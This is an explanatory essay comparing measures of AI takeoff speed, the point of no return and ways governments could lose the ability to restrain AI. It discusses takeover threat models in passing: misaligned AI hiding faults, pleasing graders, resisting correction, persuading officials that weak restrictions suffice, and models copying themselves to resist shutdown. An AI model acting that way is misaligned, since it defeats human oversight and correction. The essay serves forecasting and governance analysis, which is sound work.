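# Which measures of AI takeoff matter for safety and governance decisions

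## What is AI takeoff, and how is its speed usually measured?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Human-level AI can do most intellectual work about as well as a person, and AI far beyond that is usually called superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of takeoff to a wide audience, and people who study the risks of AI have argued ever since about how long a takeoff would last.

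Much of the worry concerns alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. Misalignment can arise unintentionally. For example, a system trained to get high marks from a grader may learn to please the grader instead of doing the job. In a weak system, this is a nuisance that developers can correct by retraining. A system more capable than its overseers might hide the fault or resist correction. During a takeoff, AI goes from being weak to being more capable than its overseers, and it may pass a point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk.

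### Why progress might accelerate

AI research is itself intellectual work. If AI systems take over more of it, each better system speeds up the making of the next, and many writers call a very rapid version of this feedback an intelligence explosion. Bostrom put the relation in a short formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, nearly all the effort comes from people. After what Bostrom called the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so every gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

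The book illustrates this effect with an example in which a constant amount of human effort, *c*, doubles the system's ability, *I*, every 18 months. This is exponential growth, d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and it implies that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to ability. If the system also contributes effort equal to its own ability, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. At the crossover, *I* equals *c* and total effort is twice what people supply. The next doubling then takes about seven and a half months, and the one after it less than five. Eighteen months after the crossover, the formula gives infinite ability, though physical limits would intervene before that. The result depends heavily on the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system supplies all the effort, growth is only exponential.

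Bostrom concluded that takeoff would probably last years or less, though he did not rule out a slower one. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, lays out the steps of his argument and finds it unconvincing. The doubtful step concerns the time before the crossover, when a project still depends mostly on the outside world. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent perhaps 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that weak would take a long time to matter. The guide also reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes.

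AI now helps its developers much more than a search engine did. The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI. METR estimated that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations.

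In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to derive a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their own model forecasts had put the chance of an effect this large by November 2026 below 4%. They also stress that a 1.7-fold gain in overall progress is a much bigger change than a 1.7-fold gain in each employee's output.

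It is less certain whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026) observes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Kelly disputed that condition, since slower processes could absorb the gains before they compound. Cotra is a colleague of the METR team but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

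### Three measures of speed

The raw speed of a takeoff is measured by the calendar time between two fixed levels of capability or economic impact, though writers have chosen different levels.

**Bostrom's measure** is the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. This period begins when the most advanced system matches a representative adult who has ordinary reference sources and tools, and ends when a system vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for politics to adapt and for people to try one approach after another. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so people can respond through existing institutions but cannot build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so people have almost no chance to deliberate and at best could take a simple step planned in advance.

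**Christiano's measure** uses world economic output. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times in history when output doubled without first doubling over a period up to four times as long. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

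**Davidson's measure**, from Tom Davidson's report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the time AI would need to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes to their work profitable and could make them within a year if they made this a priority. "Automate" means that enough computing power exists to run a replacement for every person doing those tasks. The measure therefore reflects what AI could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

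Davidson's starting point corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. Roughly half of that economy pays for human labour, and 20% of that half is $10 trillion. Davidson thinks that by the end point, AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it tried.

These spans cover different periods. Davidson's ends about where Bostrom's begins, and Davidson guessed that Bostrom's would take less than a year. Writers also use the speed labels differently. A takeoff that Christiano would call slow could be over within several years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who define takeoff much as Bostrom did, count one that lasts months as fast. Anyone who reads that a writer expects a "slow takeoff" needs to know whose definition the writer is using.

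Davidson also estimated the length of the interval, using a method that shows how much the feedback from automated research shortens it. The estimate depends on how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) is needed to train the more capable AI, and on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess was that training would need 10,000 times as much, with anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. A rough calculation that left out any help from AI gave about eight years. A fuller simulation, which included more of the bottlenecks in human research, gave about twelve years without AI's help and about five once AI automated part of the research. When Davidson varied the uncertain inputs over many runs, the median was about three years. Davidson's personal estimate had the same median, with a 10% chance of less than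 about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

Forecasters now often put dates on milestones, and the interval between two dates is another measure of raw speed. Lifland and colleagues use the milestone "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. A later milestone is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. They expect the first to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the probability of the second arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. By these estimates, the two could arrive within a year of each other.

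### Speed as a question about time to respond

Bostrom's classes were always about how people could react. The durations are loose, with one class spanning "months or years", but the actions they allow are much more definite. People can build new institutions during a slow takeoff, use only existing ones during a moderate takeoff, and do nothing beyond what they prepared during a fast one. The classes also affect how much early preparation is worth. Bostrom argued that most early plans would go out of date before a slow takeoff as better ones emerged, but that humanity's fate in a fast takeoff would depend on what people had already put in place.

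The length of a takeoff also affects who could react to it. News of a slow takeoff would have plenty of time to spread. Developers or a government might keep a moderate takeoff secret, so that only a few insiders could act on it, although Bostrom thought intelligence agencies might well be watching the most promising projects. Outsiders would have to intervene before a fast takeoff began.

Later writers kept the same concern. Cotton-Barratt and Ord compared fast and slow scenarios to ask how people should act today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, extends this concern beyond misalignment to issues such as the rights of digital beings and AI's effect on a society's ability to find out what is true. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to force decisions on such issues far faster than human institutions were built to make them,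 with no room for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

The length of the takeoff is a proxy here for how much people could get done while their actions still made a difference. The two can differ because a takeoff may continue long after the point of no return.

### What makes a measure decision-relevant

Measuring an event differs from measuring what people need to know about it. Suppose a town below a swollen river needs six hours to evacuate by road, and forecasters can tell the mayor how high the water will rise and when it will arrive. A crest of either four or five metres would flood the streets, so the mayor would give the same order to leave, but the arrival time could change that order. If the water is twelve hours away, the mayor should send people out by road. If it is two hours away, cars would be caught on the way, so people should climb to upper floors or the nearest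 high ground.

A decision-relevant measure has to pass three tests, and the hours until the flood can pass them all:

- **Its value would change which action is best.** In symbols, let *m* be the value of the measure and *a*\*(*m*) the action with the best expected result given that value. The measure passes if *a*\*(*m*) differs between values of *m* that people consider plausible. If one action is best whatever *m* turns out to be, learning *m* is worth nothing to this decision, however interesting it may be otherwise.
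- **People can observe it before the action is due.** A gauge far upstream gives the town its hours of warning. A gauge on the town bridge may be just as accurate, but by the time it shows the flood the roads may be impassable. An estimate will do, if it is good enough to tell twelve hours from two.
- **Someone is in a position to act on it.** A hydrologist who knows the arrival time but cannot reach the mayor has a correct number and no evacuation.

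Aviation has a measure designed to meet these conditions. *Calculating takeoff speeds* (Bourne, 2009) describes a pilot who is accelerating down the runway when an alarm signals a critical loss of oil pressure in one engine. The alarm is the same at any speed, but the right response depends on whether the plane has reached V1, the decision speed. Below V1, the pilot can still brake and stay on the ground; from V1 onwards, it is safer to take off with the fault. Crews calculate V1 before the run begins because nobody could do it in the seconds after an alarm.

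Whether a measure is relevant depends on the decision and on who is making it. Engineers designing a levee years ahead need to know how high the worst flood will rise, but hours of warning are no use to them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has said that it may meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. Anthropic can track this rate internally and change its plans accordingly, but a legislator who wanted to act on it would have METR's headline estimate without most of the evidence behind it.

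## Why can two takeoffs of the same speed call for different decisions?

Two takeoffs can last equally long and still leave people with very different chances to influence the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) explains why. It objects to using gross world product, the total output of the world economy, to forecast when powerful AI will arrive and how suddenly. One example it gives of this use is Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

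### Economic growth and the point of no return

People who hope to reduce the risk from AI need to know how long they have until the point of no return, after which they can no longer do so, however fast the economy is growing. Kokotajlo thought this point could well come years before AI noticeably raised growth, though he allowed that the two might coincide or growth might rise first.

Both events would be effects of AI's abilities, but perhaps of different abilities and after different delays. Let *G* be the date when AI gains the abilities needed to accelerate the world economy, and *g* the delay before growth actually rises. Let *P* be the date when AI gains the abilities needed to cause a point of no return, and *p* the delay before that point arrives. Then:

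time from the point of no return to faster growth = (*G* + *g*) − (*P* + *p*)

Growth is a good guide to the point of no return only if this difference is small. That would normally require the two sets of abilities to arrive together and the two delays to be similar. Kokotajlo put the burden of proof on anyone who expects this.

The point of no return might come before AI transforms the economy, partly because new abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems and become cheaper later. AI has to cost less than human workers before it can replace them across the economy, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to secretly control a political faction. Firms also need time to design products, build factories and win customers from established competitors. A political or military takeover could be quicker, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two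 years.

If its developers had used a faulty safety method, a misaligned AI might only have to persuade the people in charge that the method had worked, rather than take over a government. Many respected people would probably already be saying that it had.

One objection is that AI can be economically useful in far more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so at least some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replied that AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%, before growth accelerated, and by then it might also be able to do the particular tasks that lead to a point of no return. This reply makes the order of events uncertain, so growth is an unreliable guide, but it gives weaker support to his view that the point of no return will probably come first.

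Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. Other peoples could do little to reverse this, yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth had already been speeding up by 1700, using population as a rough stand-in for output. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, and 0.76% a year from 1700 to 1820. Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards, since it doubles a population in 500 years. Kokotajlo maintained that the point of no return had passed before 1700, but accepted that the precedent supported his argument less than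 he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth should accelerate there first.

### Five conditions that people care about

Kokotajlo proposed describing a takeoff by what the world is like in the crucial period, the stretch of time leading up to the first major potential point of no return. Kokotajlo listed five conditions that people care about when they ask how fast takeoff will be:

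- Smaller AI failures happen before any catastrophic one, so people can learn from them.
- The most important AI systems are diverse, and not all adapted copies of one model.
- Many more people are worried about AI, and they are much more worried than before.
- Several projects are competing, so a few developers do not account for most of the progress.
- The world is already changing strangely, with important events happening fast and new technologies upsetting earlier expectations.

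The more fully these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff is by Kokotajlo's definition, which does not include calendar time. He admitted that the definition was imprecise but preferred it to a precise definition of something less important. When another commenter suggested adding the level of cooperation between everyone involved, he agreed that the list was not exhaustive.

Some of these conditions may do harm as well as good. A strange, fast-changing world might alert people to the danger or overwhelm them, and close competition leaves each developer less time to slow down for safety. People also can't decide when to act from these conditions alone. A regulator who knows that smaller failures will happen still has to decide whether to wait for one, and that depends on how long before the point of no return it would happen.

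Three of the conditions become more useful for decisions when restated as lengths of time:

- The **iteration window** is the time during which developers have near-dangerous systems but do not yet have catastrophically dangerous ones. A near-dangerous system can show the failures that would be catastrophic in a stronger system, but is too weak to cause the catastrophe itself. The window limits how much people can learn from smaller failures.
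- The **warning interval** is the time between the first clear warning sign and the point of no return. It limits what people can do once they are worried.
- The **lead** is how long after the most advanced developer a follower reaches the same capability. It describes how close the competition is.

### Two scenarios in which growth misleads

Kokotajlo described a scenario in which takeoff is slow by his definition but fast by Christiano's. Companies make large profits from weaker AI systems, but the technology takes years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Meanwhile, smaller failures are common, many projects compete, and people become alarmed. When a dangerous system arrives, it needs little time to neutralise its opponents, so the point of no return passes before growth accelerates. AI research then speeds up so sharply that world growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with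 no period of roughly 30% growth in between.

In the other scenario, a government partners with a leading technology company and takes over the country's major computing centres. The project builds a human-level AI by scaling up existing designs. The system costs $10,000 per hour of thought and is poor at handling objects, but it is better than people at science and at predicting human behaviour. It soon neutralises its opposition, perhaps by convincing the government that a few restrictions will keep it safe. Those restrictions, its cost and a shortage of computing power then delay its effects on the economy. Growth picks up gradually enough that this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, although the point of no return came early and with little warning.

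An official who relied on growth would underestimate the time to prepare in the commercial AI scenario and overestimate it in the government project scenario. Kokotajlo's definition correctly reflects the chance to prepare in both, but a takeoff that is slow in his sense can still be unsafe, as in the commercial scenario, where people lose control despite years of warnings.

Growth can also mislead without any takeover. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Because the AI part starts small, it can grow for years without much effect on total output. Suppose the AI part triples every year while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then grows about 2.2-fold in the four years before it first doubles within a year, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. If the AI part quadruples every year instead, total output grows only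 about 1.7-fold in those four years, and takeoff is fast. The AI part grows at a steady rate in both cases, and its starting size doesn't affect the result.

### An example with three worlds

The numbers in this example are invented. A roomy world and a cramped world each take 12 months to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, and in both, the point of no return comes at the end of those 12 months. The other intervals can begin before takeoff, so they may last longer than 12 months.

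| | Roomy world | Cramped world |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI to superintelligence | 12 months | 12 months |
| Iteration window | 24 months | 3 months |
| Warning interval | 18 months | 2 months |
| Lead | 9 months | 1 month |

Suppose developers need four months to find a fault in a near-dangerous system, change the training and check that the change worked. They have time to do this six times before they have catastrophically dangerous systems in the roomy world, but not once in the cramped world. In the cramped world they therefore need safety methods that work the first time. If they have none, they should delay building the more dangerous systems.

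Suppose legislators need 12 months to pass a law and bring it into force. In the roomy world, they can wait for a clear warning, use that evidence to write the law, and finish six months before the point of no return. In the cramped world, a law begun after the warning would take effect ten months after the point of no return. Legislators there should act before the warning, perhaps by passing rules that take effect automatically when a specified warning sign appears.

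Suppose the leading developer needs six months of safety work before its next system is safe to build. If it has a nine-month lead, it can pause capabilities work, finish the safety work and resume with three months of its lead left. If it has a one-month lead, the nearest follower will catch up when five months of the safety work remain. In that case, the leader would do better to agree on a joint slowdown with its followers beforehand, or ask governments to impose one.

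In another world, takeoff lasts five years but the point of no return comes in the second month. Bostrom would class this as a moderate takeoff, and a government going by its length might spend the first year on public consultation. But people could do little to reduce the risk for at least 58 of the 60 months. Unless a clear warning had come well before human-level AI, legislators would need the same automatic rules as in the cramped world, even though takeoff lasts five times as long.

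A real example is the conversation between Kokotajlo and another AI researcher, Ege Erdil, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at around 20%. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They still agreed that society needs a workable plan, and that countries should stop antagonising China if they think safety will require a global treaty. They disagreed more about dates than about speed, but settling that dispute would not have changed this advice.

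### The case for measuring speed

The invented worlds show that speed and the best decision can come apart, but not how often they would. In practice the intervals may tend to shrink together, because faster AI progress shortens all of them. Let *x* be the capability of the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence, and let *v*(*x*) be how fast the frontier advances at that level. The time it takes to go from level *a* to level *b* is:

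time = ∫ₐᵇ d*x* / *v*(*x*)

For raw speed, *a* is human-level AI and *b* is superintelligence. For the iteration window, *a* is where systems become near-dangerous and *b* is where they become catastrophically dangerous. If progress is twice as fast at every level, both times halve. The lead also halves if followers speed up equally, and the warning interval shrinks to the extent that AI progress determines it. The roomy world's intervals of 24, 18 and 9 months would become 12, 9 and 4.5. Legislators would still need 12 months to pass a law, so they could no longer wait for the warning before starting.

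News that progress has sped up is therefore a good reason to prepare earlier. But raw speed and the iteration window are measured over different ranges of capability. If progress accelerates sharply after human-level AI, a short takeoff may follow years in which developers had near-dangerous systems to learn from. We also can't infer from speed the level at which systems become dangerous. If progress in the cramped world were half as fast, its iteration window would still be only six months, a quarter of the roomy world's. The leading developer's lead could also grow as progress speeds up, if its research accelerates and its rivals' research does not.

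Another argument for speed is that it is easier to measure, since governments publish figures for economic output and no one publishes the length of the warning interval. Kokotajlo answered that it is better to define the right thing imprecisely than the wrong thing precisely, and that better substitutes for world output were likely to exist. That is a fair answer about what to aim for, but officials who must decide this year still need something they can measure.

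Speed is also hard to measure. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell points out that "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians have to combine very different goods into one figure, and new goods have no earlier prices to compare with. Even with unusual access to Anthropic's evidence, METR could give only a wide range for the speed-up in AI research.

Kokotajlo conceded that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy than world output. Investors pay for expected profits, so share prices can rise long before output does. But he added in the EA Forum discussion that market value was still not a great measure, since some of the same objections apply. For example, a secret government project might have little effect on share prices. High prices also do not show whether people will get a warning in time.

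Christiano disagreed with Kokotajlo about the order of events. According to a review that Kokotajlo later added to the forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product, so they could put each new system to work across the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. This makes *g* small in the formula for the order of events.

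Kokotajlo found this helpful but was not persuaded. Short development cycles reduce only one source of delay, and they do not help if AI is too expensive to replace most workers or if a government keeps it secret. The forum version also mentions a possibility raised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that regulation could keep AI from transforming the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around the rules. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that AI progress had doubled in speed. Patel's example shows that commercial and technical progress can diverge for a time, although revenue is not the same measure as world output.

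Speed is therefore still useful as one input to a decision. If METR's estimate rose from two to four, people would have good reason to expect less time for almost everything and to prepare sooner, but they still wouldn't know whether the iteration window was three months or 24. Economic growth is less useful, especially as reassurance. A sharp rise caused by AI would be strong evidence that AI had become powerful, but the point of no return could be near even if growth stays normal.

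### Is a slow takeoff a source of safety?

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Wells's *Driverless* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible.

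Christiano also told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. This is hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff as he defined it in 2018. At its recent growth rate of about 3% a year, world output takes more than 23 years to double. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and output doubled over the following year, no four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would be fast. If output took several more years to accelerate, the takeoff might still count as slow. But people could lose control before it did, which is the order Kokotajlo expected.

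AI progress could accelerate suddenly even if it has been gradual so far. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, from September 2026, Christiano wrote that AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that the six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. He added that such rapid progress would make alignment harder and failures more damaging, so speed is still part of the danger.

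A slow takeoff gives people time to learn and prepare, but it makes them safer only if they use that time. The gradual years have brought some of the benefits people hoped for. Christiano cites recent incidents as evidence that the way developers train AI agents could lead the agents to undermine human control. These are the smaller failures on Kokotajlo's list, and they have come early enough for people to study them. But Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond appropriately.

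Christiano advises developers to pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligent system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which would make it too risky for the developers to slow down even if they saw things going wrong.

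## What is the point of no return, and can it be dated?

Measuring a warning interval, or judging whether a law would come in time, requires some idea of when the point of no return will arrive. In a short October 2020 essay, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo applied the idea to career plans. Someone who expects an AI takeover soon has reason to avoid plans that take many years to produce results. Kokotajlo argued that those results can come too late even if they come before AI rules the world.

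The essay gives three examples in which it is too late although no AI holds political power:

- A developer keeps a superhuman AI in confinement, and nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Their AI might need years to conquer the world, but people could oppose it only with another unaligned AI.
- Weak, specialised AI systems are spreading through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than safety methods do, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. A campaign might have worked earlier, when there was less opposition.
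- AI is weak at most things but very good at persuasion. Powerful factions use it so effectively that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

In the examples about the economy and persuasion, people lose their influence before AI reaches human level, so a timeline that starts at human-level AI would start after the point of no return. Both losses are also political, and people sometimes recover from political losses.

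Kokotajlo found the same idea in remarks by the philosopher Toby Ord about existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. The effects of climate change lag far behind its causes, so people could pass the point of no return long before the worst harm occurs. Ord therefore advised focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the disaster.

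### Does influence run out on a single day?

Kokotajlo allowed that people might lose control gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. Critics who commented on his essay thought that control would normally be lost gradually and that no single date would mark the loss. One compared the question to asking when it becomes too late to catch a falling ball. The ball speeds up by about 9.8 metres per second every second, so a net that can stop a ball moving at 9.8 metres per second is useful for about one second after the ball is dropped, and a net that can stop one moving twice as fast is useful for about two. The answer depends on the strength of the net as well as the speed of the ball.

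The same critic argued that people had been losing influence for decades, for instance when OpenAI launched, or when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not abandon his other work in 1960 to work on alignment. Kokotajlo replied that he meant the loss of the influence people have now, and that the point of no return is always relative to a particular group. His reply addresses past losses but not a gradual decline in the future. If a group's influence shrinks by 10% a year, it loses half after about six and a half years and 90% after about 22 years. Either date could be the point of no return, depending on how much loss is too much.

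Influence can grow as well as shrink. Another commenter observed that people are trying to shape outcomes they can't yet foresee, and will know more later. A safety project that is hopeless today because nobody understands the problem might have a good chance of succeeding in two years and no chance in five.

Climate researchers have had a similar argument about tipping points. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object that the thresholds are very uncertain and may not exist. In some climate models, the same emissions sometimes shut down a major system of Atlantic currents and sometimes do not. If scientists seem to announce a precise threshold and no catastrophe follows when the world crosses it, the public may stop believing them. People who think it is already too late may give up, although every fraction of a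 degree still matters. Kopp and colleagues see a use for tipping points in governance only where it is clear what each organisation would do differently if it knew one was near.

### A date for each action

Despite these criticisms, the idea is still usable if the date is tied to a particular action and a chosen chance of success. *The point of no return for climate action*, by Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, defines the climate version as the last year in which the world could start cutting emissions and still have a 67% chance of staying below 2 °C of warming in 2100. That year is 2035 if the share of renewable energy then rises by two percentage points a year, and 2045 if it rises by five. If the acceptable risk of failure is 5% instead of 33%, the slower programme has to start by 2022. The date therefore varies by up to 23 years depending on the action and the accepted risk, even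 though the climate is the same in all three cases.

The same definition works for AI. Let *q*(*t*) be the chance that an action succeeds if it starts at time *t*, and let *θ* be the lowest chance of success the decision-maker will accept. The point of no return for that action is the last *t* at which *q*(*t*) is at least *θ*.

As an invented example, suppose that a company will release a catastrophically dangerous model within the next 60 months unless someone prevents it, and that every month is equally likely. A researcher could find a way to make the model safe, a government could ban it, or the company could cancel it. Each action works if it is complete before the release and fails otherwise. An action that takes *L* months then has this chance of success, as judged today:

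*q*(*t*) = 1 − (*t* + *L*)/60

| Action | Time needed | Latest start for a 50% chance | Latest start for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher makes the model safe | 24 months | Month 6 | 12 months ago |
| Government bans the model | 12 months | Month 18 | Today |
| Company cancels the model | 1 month | Month 29 | Month 11 |

All three face the same danger, but the researcher runs out of time almost two years before the company does. A student choosing a doctoral topic may already be too late when legislators still have a year and a half. One actor's deadline is therefore a poor guide to another's. If the researcher announces in month 7 that the point of no return has passed, the government should treat this as a reason to start work on the ban.

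Actors differ in what they can achieve as well as in how long they need. A company can stop only its own training, and a government can stop only the companies in its territory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An action that needs several governments also has to begin while all of them are still willing to negotiate.

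The example also supports part of the critics' case. Nothing special happens in month 18. The ban's chance of success is 52% if work starts in month 17 and 48% if it starts in month 19, and each month of delay lowers it by the same 1.7 percentage points until it reaches zero. A 40% chance of preventing a catastrophe is still well worth taking, so passing the 50% mark is no reason to give up. The decision-maker mainly needs to know how much each month of delay reduces the chance of success and whether they would learn enough by waiting to justify that loss.

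The date also moves as time passes. If month 18 arrives without a release, the ban's chance of success is 71% rather than 50%, because an earlier release has been ruled out. The government could then wait until month 36 and still have an even chance. But a government that planned to wait for this reason would ignore the 30% of cases in which the release comes before month 18.

### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

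The example assumes that everyone knows how likely a release is in each month, and that a ban would work. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines the harder question of what could make governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* (2026) of an earlier report concludes that the only acceptable course is to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it. *The Closing Window* makes the more modest case that governments should keep open the option of restraining AI.

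The restraint Barnett has in mind is based on an agreement that he and other MIRI researchers proposed with Scher. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (total arithmetic operations), somewhat less than developers used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. States would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that would undermine the limits, and check one another's compliance. The largest cluster allowed outside a monitored site would have the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

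The regime targets training because training is much easier to detect than use. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before a catastrophically dangerous model exists. His definition of that term also includes models that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. Some of these would be too weak to cause a catastrophe themselves. Barnett thinks existing models fall outside the definition, but METR's later estimate that AI has greatly accelerated research at Anthropic makes this harder to defend.

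Barnett describes 15 pathways by which governments could lose the option, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Training limits | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including longer running times | Training spread across many small clusters; failure of research restrictions | |
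| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can survive without human help | | |
| Political feasibility | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips fairly easily, but smuggling and sales to small buyers make existing ones harder to find. States might also stockpile chips before a ban or hide them at military sites. If states did not trust devices that monitor chips, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would also lose the use of existing AI.

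**Training limits.** Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² after a little over four years at the slowest rate, or less than 14 months at the fastest. Anyone could then train it without approval. Governments could lower the limits, but they would have to find ever smaller clusters, and the approach would fail if a single consumer chip were enough.

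Deleting a dangerous model would not restore the earlier situation, because its developer could not prove to other states that no copy survives. The largest openly available models fit in about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Governments would have to monitor chip use as well as model training. Once a model was public, or could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown, even drastic measures such as disrupting electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses might fail.

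Restraining AI could become politically infeasible. Businesses, armies and the public may come to depend on AI, and AI companies are likely to lobby against restraint. Major powers may refuse intrusive inspections, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted them for nuclear weapons. A war between the United States and China could make negotiation impossible.

Barnett also charts which pathways could cause or aggravate others. Eight of the 15 could directly lead to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model, which could in turn lead to its release. More than half could cause or aggravate a refusal of inspections. Barnett classes such a refusal as reversible, since a later government could change its mind. But it could still do permanent damage, because research restrictions may fail while it lasts, and nobody can take back the better algorithms that researchers then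 discover.

### Does an unknown date mean that governments should act now?

Barnett concludes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Researchers do not know how many untracked chips would be too many, cannot predict a model's abilities before training it, and do not know how to measure whether it could start a dangerous chain of AI research. Governments may learn where the threshold was only after crossing it, so he advises them to act early. In the example, this means insisting on a high chance of success, and the 80% column shows how much earlier that can make the deadline. The column also shows a weakness of the advice, because if the required chance is high enough, every action is overdue and the standard no longer helps governments decide what to do first.

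People who favour limits on training disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would make training illegal above a set amount of compute. Those four thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

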